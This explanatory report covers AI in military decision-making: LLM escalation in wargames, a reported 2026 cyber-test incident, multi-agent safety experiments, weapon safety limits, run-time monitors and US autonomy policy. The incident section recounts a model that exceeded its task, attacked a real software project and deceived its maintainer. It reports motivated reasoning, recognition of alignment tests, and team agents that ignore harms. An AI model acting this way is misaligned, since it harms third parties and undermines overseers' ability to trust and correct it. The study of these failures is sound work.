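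The benchmark also tested consistency, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The researchers shuffled the options every time and used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness. A headquarters could change that setting to get the same answer to the same question, but a slightly different question might still produce a different answer. Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, which would be a problem for allied staffs who consult the same model in their own languages.

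Wording can presumably lower escalation as well as raise it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame. This is a good reason to set these systems up carefully, but it is weaker evidence about how they would behave in an unfamiliar crisis, where the instructions may not fit and nobody has tested their effect.

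### Whether simulated choices match real ones

A model might also behave differently when the crisis is real. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked models to assess the war on Iran as it unfolded. After the damage to the Natanz nuclear facility in early March, they generally rated a nuclear detonation as highly unlikely and nuclear threats as plausible. Some overestimated the chance that the war would make Iran formally abandon its non-proliferation commitments, rating it as likely.

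These forecasts are much less escalatory than the moves in Payne's games. But the models were predicting what governments would do, not advising them, so the forecasts don't show that the models would recommend restraint. The comparison mainly suggests that a model's behaviour in one role is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

The opposite mismatch, in which a model treats a real situation as a simulation, is more dangerous because the model may do things that would be harmless in an exercise. Something close to this happened in July 2026.

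### The British cyber test of July 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, of how well several models could hack. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice at the time. It also switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models to prevent misuse for hacking.

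On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used deception to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted but treats the incident as serious.

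The test conditions explain how the model could reach strangers, but they don't fully explain why it attacked them. The test ran without filters against hacking, but nobody had instructed the model to leave the simulated network. Those filters would be on for an ordinary customer, but a military cyber unit might need them off to do its job. Which restrictions a military customer must accept is part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

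In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reported on AISI's attempt to find the cause. They went back to the moment just before the attack and edited the model's own summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue, while simulating every response from the outside world, or stopped and asked it about the situation.

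Once the summary contained about four of these additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it was left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit order not to attack cut the rate to 3 samples in 25, though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 per cent. An order might work better in the user's instructions, where orders usually appear, than in a summary.

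Five of the six other models in these replays also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between what they said and what they did depended on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a commander who asks a planning agent about the rules of engagement and gets perfect answers has learned fairly little about what it will do forty steps into a difficult task.

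Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 was engaged in "motivated reasoning". Its justifications often rested on evidence that proved nothing, and the clearly invalid ones always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let it continue the task. The researchers suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details. Such reasoning also makes supervision harder, because someone checking a model's written reasoning may accept a bad action that comes with a plausible excuse.

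AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to a target outside the task, and the main reason in its written reasoning for not doing so when it didn't try.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
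| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |

Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would have almost eliminated the problem for a force using it, while moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra would have introduced it. The force could not have predicted either change from the version numbers. GPT-5.5's perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks, because its stated reasons for not attacking were mostly practical obstacles, and it might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

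The newer Claude models' low rates are also hard to interpret, because these models recognised far more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested for alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of samples. AISI therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

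This confusion could be worse for armed forces, which train in simulations for operations they hope never to carry out. An agent that has spent a year in exercises with invented enemies and made-up coordinates could reasonably treat the next scenario as another exercise. Telling it that the scenario is real may not be enough, since exercise scripts often include the same claim.

### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

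A headquarters would probably divide the work among several agents, for example one to read intelligence, one to rank targets and one to plan routes. One might hope the agents would catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Claude models on civilian tasks. It compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

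In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it was impossible to do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else were discharged. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up, over about 30 runs of each arrangement.

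Teams of agents sacrificed more patient safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. Neither a model's general ability nor its score on one task predicted how its teams would behave on another.

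Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole finished program. When they found that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap well for only one model.

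Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most effective measure was having the manager write a safety document and name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought teams back to roughly the single agent's standard with every model on the sepsis task and with all but one on the news task.

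The team agents stayed within their assignments while the whole project went wrong, whereas Mythos 5 went beyond its assignment in AISI's test. Telling every agent to show more initiative might fix the team's problem but make overreach worse. A safety lead is a neater solution because only one agent gets wider authority and the others keep their narrow jobs. But a safety lead on a targeting staff would need a source outside the shared database to catch an outdated entry, as with the strike on the school in Minab.

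### Which military roles the evidence reaches

Neither AISI's test nor the team experiment involved a military system, so how well the results apply to a military job depends on how closely that job resembles the tasks tested. Planning is the military job most like those tasks, because a planning agent reads long documents, works through many steps, and often has to trade one goal against another by a deadline.

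Target nomination, in which software proposes objects to attack, is nearly as close a parallel to the July incident when a language model ranks the targets or writes the justification. One reportedly did so with Maven in the war on Iran. A model inclined to finish its task might find reasons to keep a doubtful target on the list. The July incident is a reason to test for this, but it doesn't show that it happens.

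Cyber defence involves work similar to AISI's test. An agent that traces an attack back through the internet will reach other people's machines, such as a hospital server that the attacker has hijacked. Whether the agent may shut that server down is a question of scope, which is what Mythos 5 got wrong. A defensive agent confined to its own network would be much less worrying than one allowed to pursue attackers outside it.

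The evidence on language-model agents is of little use for judging a ship's gun that fires only at fast, low objects closing on the ship. The gun's software cannot reinterpret an instruction, wrongly infer that an airliner is part of an exercise, or look for another way to complete its task. The shootdowns by Patriot and Aegis are far better evidence about such weapons. The evidence on agents would become more relevant if a navy let a language model choose the zones and speeds in the gun's rules, because the model's planning errors could then reach the gun as valid settings.

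## Engineering limits on what a system can do when it errs

Nobody can rule out errors in a classifier, a planning agent or a tired crew, so engineers also limit how much harm an error can do. They can confine a weapon to an area, cap the number of shots it can fire, disable it after a set time, or let a simpler program overrule it. Most of these limits are much older than AI, and many work even when nothing in the weapon detects the mistake. But an enemy can evade some of these limits and exploit others to switch off a defence.

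### How much harm one fault can do

The basic calculation is a product:

expected unintended engagements = p × n

The expected number of unintended engagements is pn, where p is the share of engagements that go wrong and n is the number the system can carry out before somebody stops it. A force that launches 200 munitions with an error rate of 1 per cent should expect two unintended engagements. Reducing p takes better recognition, which is slow to achieve and hard to prove. Reducing n is often easier, because n depends on things an engineer can count, such as ammunition, fuel and rate of fire.

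*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares four radar-hunting weapons, two of which are hypothetical drones. Suppose all four use the same seeker, which has begun to mistake friendly or civilian equipment for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person chooses | Time in the air | Wrong targets before anyone can react |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | One radar | About 4½ minutes | One, close to the intended radar |
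| Harpy, a loitering munition | An area | More than 2½ hours | One, anywhere in the area |
| Drone that asks before each shot | Each radar | 8 to 24 hours | One |
| Drone that does not ask | An area | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

Even a weapon with a low error rate can make many errors if it has enough encounters. Scharre imagines a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly unit at each encounter. The Patriot units in Iraq in 2003 had at most about 2.5 million such encounters. Without human intervention, such a weapon could have shot down about 250 friendly aircraft.

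The average also doesn't show the worst case, which depends on whether the munitions fail separately or together. In each row below, the force launches 200 munitions and averages two unintended engagements.

| How the munitions fail | Chance of no unintended engagements | Chance of 20 or more | Most that one fault can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 13% | Practically none | 1 |
| In ten batches of 20, each running different software | 90% | 10% | 20 |
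| All together | 99% | 1% | 200 |

The bottom row describes a common-mode failure. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Every map shows the date line, but testers had missed its effect on the software. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way (though they may if they all work from the same wrong database).

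Using ten kinds of software instead of one makes an accident more likely but the largest accident much smaller. That is probably worthwhile where a single disaster could start a war. It works only if the programs really differ, since ten classifiers trained on the same images may all fail in the same fog. Each program would also need its own trials.

Launching in stages limits the harm from a shared fault. If the force sends 20 munitions and checks the results before sending more, the fault can cause at most 20 wrong engagements. But a large raid may not leave time to check.

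### Area, time, target and shots

An area limit protects everything outside the boundary, and a time limit ends the search before the commander's information goes out of date. A smaller area also holds fewer harmless objects to mistake for targets. LOCAAS, an American flying munition that searched for missile launchers, could cover 62 square miles. If that area held 800 civilian vehicles, and the software wrongly matched one vehicle in a thousand, the chance of at least one false match would be 55 per cent. In an area a tenth of the size, with 80 vehicles, the chance would be 8 per cent.

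The Pentagon tested LOCAAS successfully but never fielded it. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, explains that officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A data link could have let an operator step in, but it would have raised the cost and given the enemy something else to attack.

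Moving targets push commanders towards looser limits. The Navy's TASM, an anti-ship missile from the early 1980s, searched the whole area its target could have reached since launch. That area quadruples when the elapsed time doubles. The Navy never used TASM in combat and has since retired it.

An enemy can also deceive a weapon about its position. If false satellite signals place a drone 5 kilometres east of its true position, the drone will stay inside its boundary according to those signals but search an area 5 kilometres too far west. Timers are harder to interfere with because they can run on a clock inside the weapon.

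A target limit restricts the weapon to certain kinds of object. CNAS describes software that compares what the sensor detects with a library of approved targets and allows an attack only when it finds a match. This works well for the Harpy, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues class among older weapons that behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. The limit is much weaker when a learned classifier does the matching, because it then fails whenever the classifier does. A weapon allowed to attack only tanks will attack a bus that it has classified as a tank. Limits on speed, height or radar emissions are stronger because they don't rely on the classifier.

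A cap on shots works even if the weapon's position, clock and classifier are all wrong. However, an enemy can use up the permitted shots with decoys. The ship that has time for twenty shots could be set to stop after eight until an officer approves more, but against ten missiles a late approval would let at least two through. The officer could prevent this by approving more shots before the eight run out, which takes some attention but doesn't interrupt the firing.

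Designers can also combine automatic limits with human approval. C-RAM, a gun system that protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells, automatically creates a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person still approves every target. Scharre considers this close to ideal, because the software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could and the person can react to the unexpected. But the software can protect only aircraft that it has identified as friendly. The jets that the Gettysburg fired at were "unknown" in its system, so a no-fire sector would not have protected them.

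### Mines and self-neutralisation

Navies used weapons they could not call back long before they had computers. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides laid mines that broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, China's delegate said that these mines had killed five to six hundred Chinese civilians.

The convention that followed forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of the minelayer losing control of them. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. A mine can meet these rules without recognising anything. In a typical moored mine, tension in the cable keeps the firing mechanism armed, and the mechanism disarms when the cable breaks.

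The convention set no deadline for disarming a mine that stays on its mooring, and states promised only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless after a limited time. Outside observers also find it hard to tell whether a safety mechanism has worked. When mines drifted across the Black Sea in the spring of 2022, the Turkish and Romanian navies had to treat each one as live, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other.

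A 1996 protocol on landmines added numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must leave no more than 1 in 1,000 working after 120 days. A field of 10,000 such mines could therefore have 1,000 live ones after 30 days and ten after 120 days. The backup is typically a battery that runs flat without needing a signal. A fault in the self-destruct mechanism should not affect it, so the two safeguards are close to independent.

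Self-neutralisation is one of the most reliable limits when a system is under attack, because jamming cannot stop a battery from running down. But an enemy who knows when the batteries will run down can wait until then, and the defender may have to lay the minefield again under fire.

Later mines combined several limits. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low. That seems right for the Cold War Atlantic, but much of the protection came from the empty surroundings, which a weapon on a road would not have.

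### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Malicious software copies itself, so no ammunition supply limits it. In the product p × n, n can grow until no vulnerable computers are left. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyberspace capabilities, but two attacks show how much built-in limits matter in cyberspace.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. One of its attack routines ran only if the program found a certain Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters from either of two manufacturers, operating between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Each infected USB stick could pass it to at most three computers, and it was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

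Stuxnet still spread far beyond Natanz, despite limits meant to contain it. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, roughly four in ten of them outside Iran. The destructive part did nothing on nearly all of them, because it acted only when it found the expected equipment.

NotPetya had no comparable target check. In June 2017 its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread through company networks and scrambled the files on their computers beyond recovery. Within hours it had reached computers around the world through firms with offices in Ukraine. It crippled the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. A former White House adviser put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

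Stuxnet's precision required detailed knowledge of one plant, and Iran could have defeated that attack routine by installing different converters. Denial weapons have the same weakness, because a narrow description of the target protects bystanders but also lets an enemy who learns it work out what to change. Engineering limits also help only when a weapon's owner wants them, and NotPetya's makers may not have cared who else they hit.

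### How a run-time monitor works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common design for a run-time monitor that has a complex controller, a simple backup controller and a rule for switching between them.

Suppose a learned program flies a drone that must stay inside a box on the map. The backup is a tight turn followed by circling. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

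1. The learned program proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the drone would be a tenth of a second later if it followed the command.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup turn.
4. If the simulated turn stays inside the box, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If the turn would cross the boundary, the monitor discards the command and starts the backup.

The drone begins with a safe turn available, and the monitor rejects any command that would remove it. So the drone can always stay inside its boundary, however badly the learned program flies. The guarantee depends on an accurate position estimate and on the drone turning as well as the simulation predicts.

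The switch has to happen well before the boundary. A drone's turning radius is v²/a, where v is its speed and a its sideways acceleration. At 40 metres a second and 10 metres per second squared, the radius is 160 metres. A one-second delay adds 40 metres and an allowance for position error adds 30, so the monitor must make the switch 230 metres from the boundary. At 80 metres a second, the distance is 750 metres. A drone closer than this is still inside the box but may be unable to avoid leaving it, much like the car in Hobbs and colleagues' example, which is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour.

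Engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they retrain the learned program, because the proof assumes nothing about that program. A monitor is also small enough to check thoroughly. According to Scharre, the most careful developers leave between 0.1 and 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code. At those rates, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines, would contain at least 2,000 errors, while a thousand-line monitor would probably contain none.

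### Evidence from aviation

The best evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the complex controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and saved the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

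The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) paper *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, probably because it was written later. AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those, which would be nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

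Its designers' first priority was to do no harm, for instance by never activating during aerial refuelling. Their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and preventing collisions came third. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers used these results to decide that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Gun crews would presumably also switch off a monitor that wrongly blocked their fire.

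Combat makes it harder to decide when a safety monitor should intervene. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that AI aboard an experimental fighter evaded a simulated missile. A real escape might take the aircraft very close to the ground, where a monitor set to intervene early could interrupt the manoeuvre and get the aircraft shot down.

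The monitor also needs good data. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital map of the terrain. If a supporting system fails, Auto GCAS does not intervene, which is sensible when a healthy pilot is flying. A weapon's monitor needs to intervene when its data fails, because otherwise an enemy who jams the weapon's navigation would disable the monitor and leave the learned program in control.

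Hobbs and colleagues add that monitors introduce more parts that can fail and more ways for a hacker to get in. Two monitors can also conflict, for example when avoiding the ground takes an aircraft across a boundary it must not cross. They advise against using a monitor where a simple controller can do the whole job, as is probably the case for many ship's guns.

### Why software can check a boundary but not civilian status

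To prove that a monitor works, engineers must write the rule as a condition on things the system can measure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft, at positions (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), that must stay 30 metres apart:

√[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²] − 30 ≥ 0

The rule "Do not leave this box" has the same form, with the distance to the nearest edge on the left side. A sensor can supply every number, and software can test whether a command would break the condition.

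Nobody can write "do not hit civilians" in this form, because no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian. A man carrying a long object may be a soldier or a plumber, and under the laws of war a civilian can lose protection for as long as he takes part in the fighting. A learned classifier could supply a label, but the proof would then show only that the weapon never fires at anything *labelled* civilian, without making the labels any more reliable.

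Engineers can check whether a system obeys a rule that stands in for protecting civilians, such as a no-fire circle around a hospital's coordinates. That kind of circle would have protected the school in Minab only if someone had put the school on the no-fire list.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing monitors focus mainly on avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable surface. Its framework tests whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle finish its mission, keep out of restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A military version might catch some of a planning agent's mistakes, such as a route through a no-fire area, before they reached a weapon.

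A monitor also needs a safe backup action. For an aircraft about to hit the ground, pulling up is nearly always safe. A ship's gun defending against a missile has no equivalent, since holding fire could let the missile kill the crew.

### What a weapon should do when it loses contact

A recall link lets someone stop a weapon after launch if a ceasefire begins or a school bus appears. Delay or jamming can defeat the link, and hackers can get in through it. Scharre still argues against removing it, because malware can also enter during maintenance, and without the link nobody could take back control.

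CNAS argues that requiring a real-time off switch on every weapon would be unrealistic. One American bomb releases 40 submunitions that each find a vehicle within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators. The paper adds that such a rule might drive commanders back to less precise unguided weapons. The argument is persuasive for a weapon that searches for seconds, but much less so for a drone that searches for hours.

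Losing contact with a weapon is largely not a problem on a crewed ship, where the controls run through cables and the crew can physically disable the gun if the software fails. For uncrewed weapons at a distance, the designer has to choose whether the weapon shuts down or keeps fighting when it loses contact. Anyone with a good enough jammer can switch off a weapon that shuts down, but a government cannot recall its own weapon if it keeps fighting without contact.

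| Setting | What the weapon may attack without contact | What the enemy gains by jamming | Main danger to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets a person has already approved | Free passage for anything new | The defence fails when needed |
| Fail-dangerous | The same, plus limited force in self-defence | Free passage for anything that leaves the weapon alone | It fires on a friend that it takes for an attacker |
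| Fail-deadly | New targets that it finds for itself | Very little | It goes on attacking after a ceasefire |

The middle setting still carries some risk, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also fired in self-defence. As another compromise, a commander could authorise a weapon to attack new targets for six hours and renew that authority whenever the link works. The defence could then fight for up to six hours while jammed, but it could also keep attacking for up to six hours after its government had agreed to stop. A shorter period would reduce the risk of attacks after such an agreement but increase the risk that jamming outlasts the defence's authority to fight.

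The weapon could also follow stricter rules when it loses contact with its operator. A drone guarding a beach might normally attack any vessel an operator approves but, when jammed, attack only large ships that are within 5 kilometres of the shore and heading towards it. A monitor can check position and course, but it would still need a sensor to estimate size. The weapon could instead be allowed to attack the jammer. Few civilians broadcast strong noise on military frequencies, so a simple rule can describe the target. However, an enemy might put a cheap jammer on a clinic's roof.

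Jamming rarely cuts off all communication. Scharre expects capable forces to keep short-range, low-bandwidth, jam-resistant links, so a person in a nearby vehicle could still approve targets. That puts the person closer to the fighting, which uncrewed weapons are partly meant to avoid.

A force can also set some weapons to stop when jammed and others to fight on. If 30 of 40 drones stop and the other ten fight on in waters closed to civilian ships, the enemy still faces ten drones, and the government is unable to recall only those ten, rather than all 40. Ten may be too few to stop a landing, but the enemy can't be sure which drones will stop.

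The right setting also changes with the situation. During a tense peace, a patrolling drone that attacks new targets after losing contact with its operators could start a war by itself, so fail-safe is the better choice. Once an invasion fleet is at sea and civilian ships have left, the case for fighting on is much stronger. But someone has to change the setting while the link still works. If a surprise attack opened with jamming, the drones would still be in their peacetime setting unless a commander had already changed it in response to a warning that might have been false.

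## Command rules and who may authorise autonomous fire

Armed forces decide at several levels whether a drone that can keep fighting when jammed is allowed to do so. A government or high command issues rules for an operation, a regional commander turns them into a setting for the airspace, and a ship's captain chooses what the software may do within that setting. National policy, which changes much more slowly, determines which kinds of autonomous weapon a force may own.

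### Rules of engagement and the three settings

Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom a force may shoot. They nearly always preserve the right of self-defence, which covers an attack under way (a hostile act) and the threat of an imminent one (hostile intent). Intent is harder to judge because an officer has to infer it from evidence such as an aircraft's course, height and radar emissions.

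The rules also set identification criteria, the evidence a crew needs before it may label an object hostile. Failure to answer an IFF query is weak evidence, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder wouldn't answer either. The evidence is much stronger if radar detected the object leaving an enemy launcher or if the object is transmitting the signal of a known missile seeker, and a strict rule might require both.

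Air defenders condense all this into three settings.

| Setting | The crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a direct order |
| Weapons tight | Objects it has positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly, within the rules of engagement |

A crew may fire at unidentified objects under "free" but not under "tight". Suppose a radar shows 40 objects, and the crew has identified 30 as friendly or civilian and four as hostile. Under "tight" it may fire only at the four hostile objects, but under "free" it may also fire at the six unidentified ones. If two of those six are attackers and four are friendly aircraft with faulty transponders, "tight" lets the two attackers come closer, while "free" endangers the four friendly crews.

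These settings govern what the ship may shoot at. They are separate from a weapon's automatic mode, which governs who gives the final command to fire. A gun can fire automatically under "weapons tight" if somebody has written a rule for what counts as hostile. The software applies that rule literally, so it treats a target as "positively identified" based only on what the sensors can measure.

### One watch on a ship

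Suppose a frigate is guarding a strait during a crisis. The times and limits below are invented.

| Time | What happens | Setting | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Normal traffic, with airliners overhead | Hold | Track objects; a person orders any shot |
| 17:10 | Intelligence warns that missile launchers have left their base | Tight | Recommend targets for a person to approve |
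| 17:40 | A missile hits a tanker 50 kilometres away, and controllers close the air routes | Tight | Fire by itself to the north-east, at objects below 50 metres closing faster than 600 metres a second |
| 17:52 | Missiles and slower drones cross the horizon | Free for 20 minutes, to the north-east and below 300 metres | The same; a person approves shots at anything slower |
| 18:12 | The 20 minutes run out | Tight | The same |
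| 18:30 | The ship's helicopter is due back | Tight | Recommend only |
| 20:00 | Nobody has launched anything for two hours | Hold | Track objects; a person orders any shot |

The regional air-defence commander usually decides the setting, and a captain may tighten it for his own ship but not loosen it. The captain writes the 17:40 automatic rule twelve minutes before the raid, while he still has time to check it against the closed air routes.

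A missile prompts the crew to loosen the setting, but nothing prompts them to tighten it again, so the commander gave "weapons free" an expiry time. If friendly aircraft cross that patch of sky four times an hour, there would be an average of about 1.3 crossings during the 20 minutes, compared with 8.5 if everyone forgot to change the setting back until 20:00.

The step at 18:30 is probably the most fragile, because it depends on somebody telling the frigate's crew about the flight schedule. When the USS Gettysburg fired at two returning jets, its crew believed every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier.

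All three settings allow self-defence, so a crew may always fire at something it believes is attacking, whatever expiry time is set. The crews that fired on the Tornado, the Iranian airliner and the two jets returning to the carrier all believed they were defending themselves. Stricter settings help considerably to prevent shots at distant, ambiguous objects, but they would probably have made little difference in these three cases.

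### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 governs which autonomous weapons the US military may develop and field. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person has to assess the surroundings and decide "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. The frigate's captain met that standard at 17:40, although nobody would authorise the shots individually.

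The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon's screens must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take alone. For weapons that need senior approval, testers must also show before fielding that engineers can reprogram the software fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

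Fast reprogramming helps against new decoys but weakens the evidence from earlier trials, so the Department of Defense requires further tests after each change to check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. The operational test office directs much of this work, and Hegseth ordered its staff cut by more than half.

An autonomous weapon without an exemption has to pass two senior reviews.

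| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that screens, doctrine and training allow for it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Results cover realistic conditions, including enemy action |
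| Changing conditions | The design accounts for risks to non-targets | Somebody is monitoring changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

A weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially". If every new version counted, a force that retrains its classifier monthly would need 24 reviews a year, so it will presumably treat most new versions as minor changes. That may be reasonable for a few hundred new images of netting, but the camouflage experiments showed that even a narrow addition to the training data can make a detector worse at something else.

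In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the reviews. Under a waiver, three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the directive's requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review have been met, though those requirements still apply. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

### Why most denial weapons skip the senior reviews

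The reviews cover few denial capabilities. The main exemption is for operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", as long as their targets are materiel. Other provisions exempt most of the remaining families of denial capabilities.

| Weapon | How the directive treats it | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with a person able to stop it | Supervised local defence | No |
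| Automatic jammer aimed at drones | Non-lethal force against materiel | No |
| Drone that homes in on a lorry its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised armed drone that protects other drones | Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No |
| Sea mine | Outside the directive | No |
| Drone that searches a bay for landing craft by itself | Autonomous, with no exemption | Yes |

There is a good case for the main exemption because it roughly separates targets that a simple rule can describe, such as a fast missile closing on a ship, from those that need a classifier.

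The match is imperfect, though. The Pentagon's dictionary includes ships, tanks and aircraft in "materiel" and makes no exception for those with people aboard, so a battery that automatically shoots down a crewed jet can fall within the exemption. The exemption also extends to "networked defense", in which the weapon does not have to be at the base it protects. A launcher 40 kilometres up the coast may have quite different traffic around it.

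The exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is broader because it does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks. The two drone patrols that destroyed each other over the disputed strait could plausibly qualify if an operator was able to stop them. Nobody would then have to consult the three senior officials, who might have asked what would happen when the other side's drones followed the same instruction.

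Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general standards. Officials must document why a weapon qualifies before development and again before fielding, and commanders may not use it outside the exemption without approval. For example, a commander would need the senior reviews before using a base's automatic gun against lorries on a nearby road.

### What changed in 2026

Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the secretary of defence to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The committees can learn of a waiver up to a month after it is granted, which is a long time in a war, and they cannot block it under this section. The notice is still useful because it gives Congress a written reason and duration to question later.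 Exempt weapons need no waiver, so the notices will not cover them.

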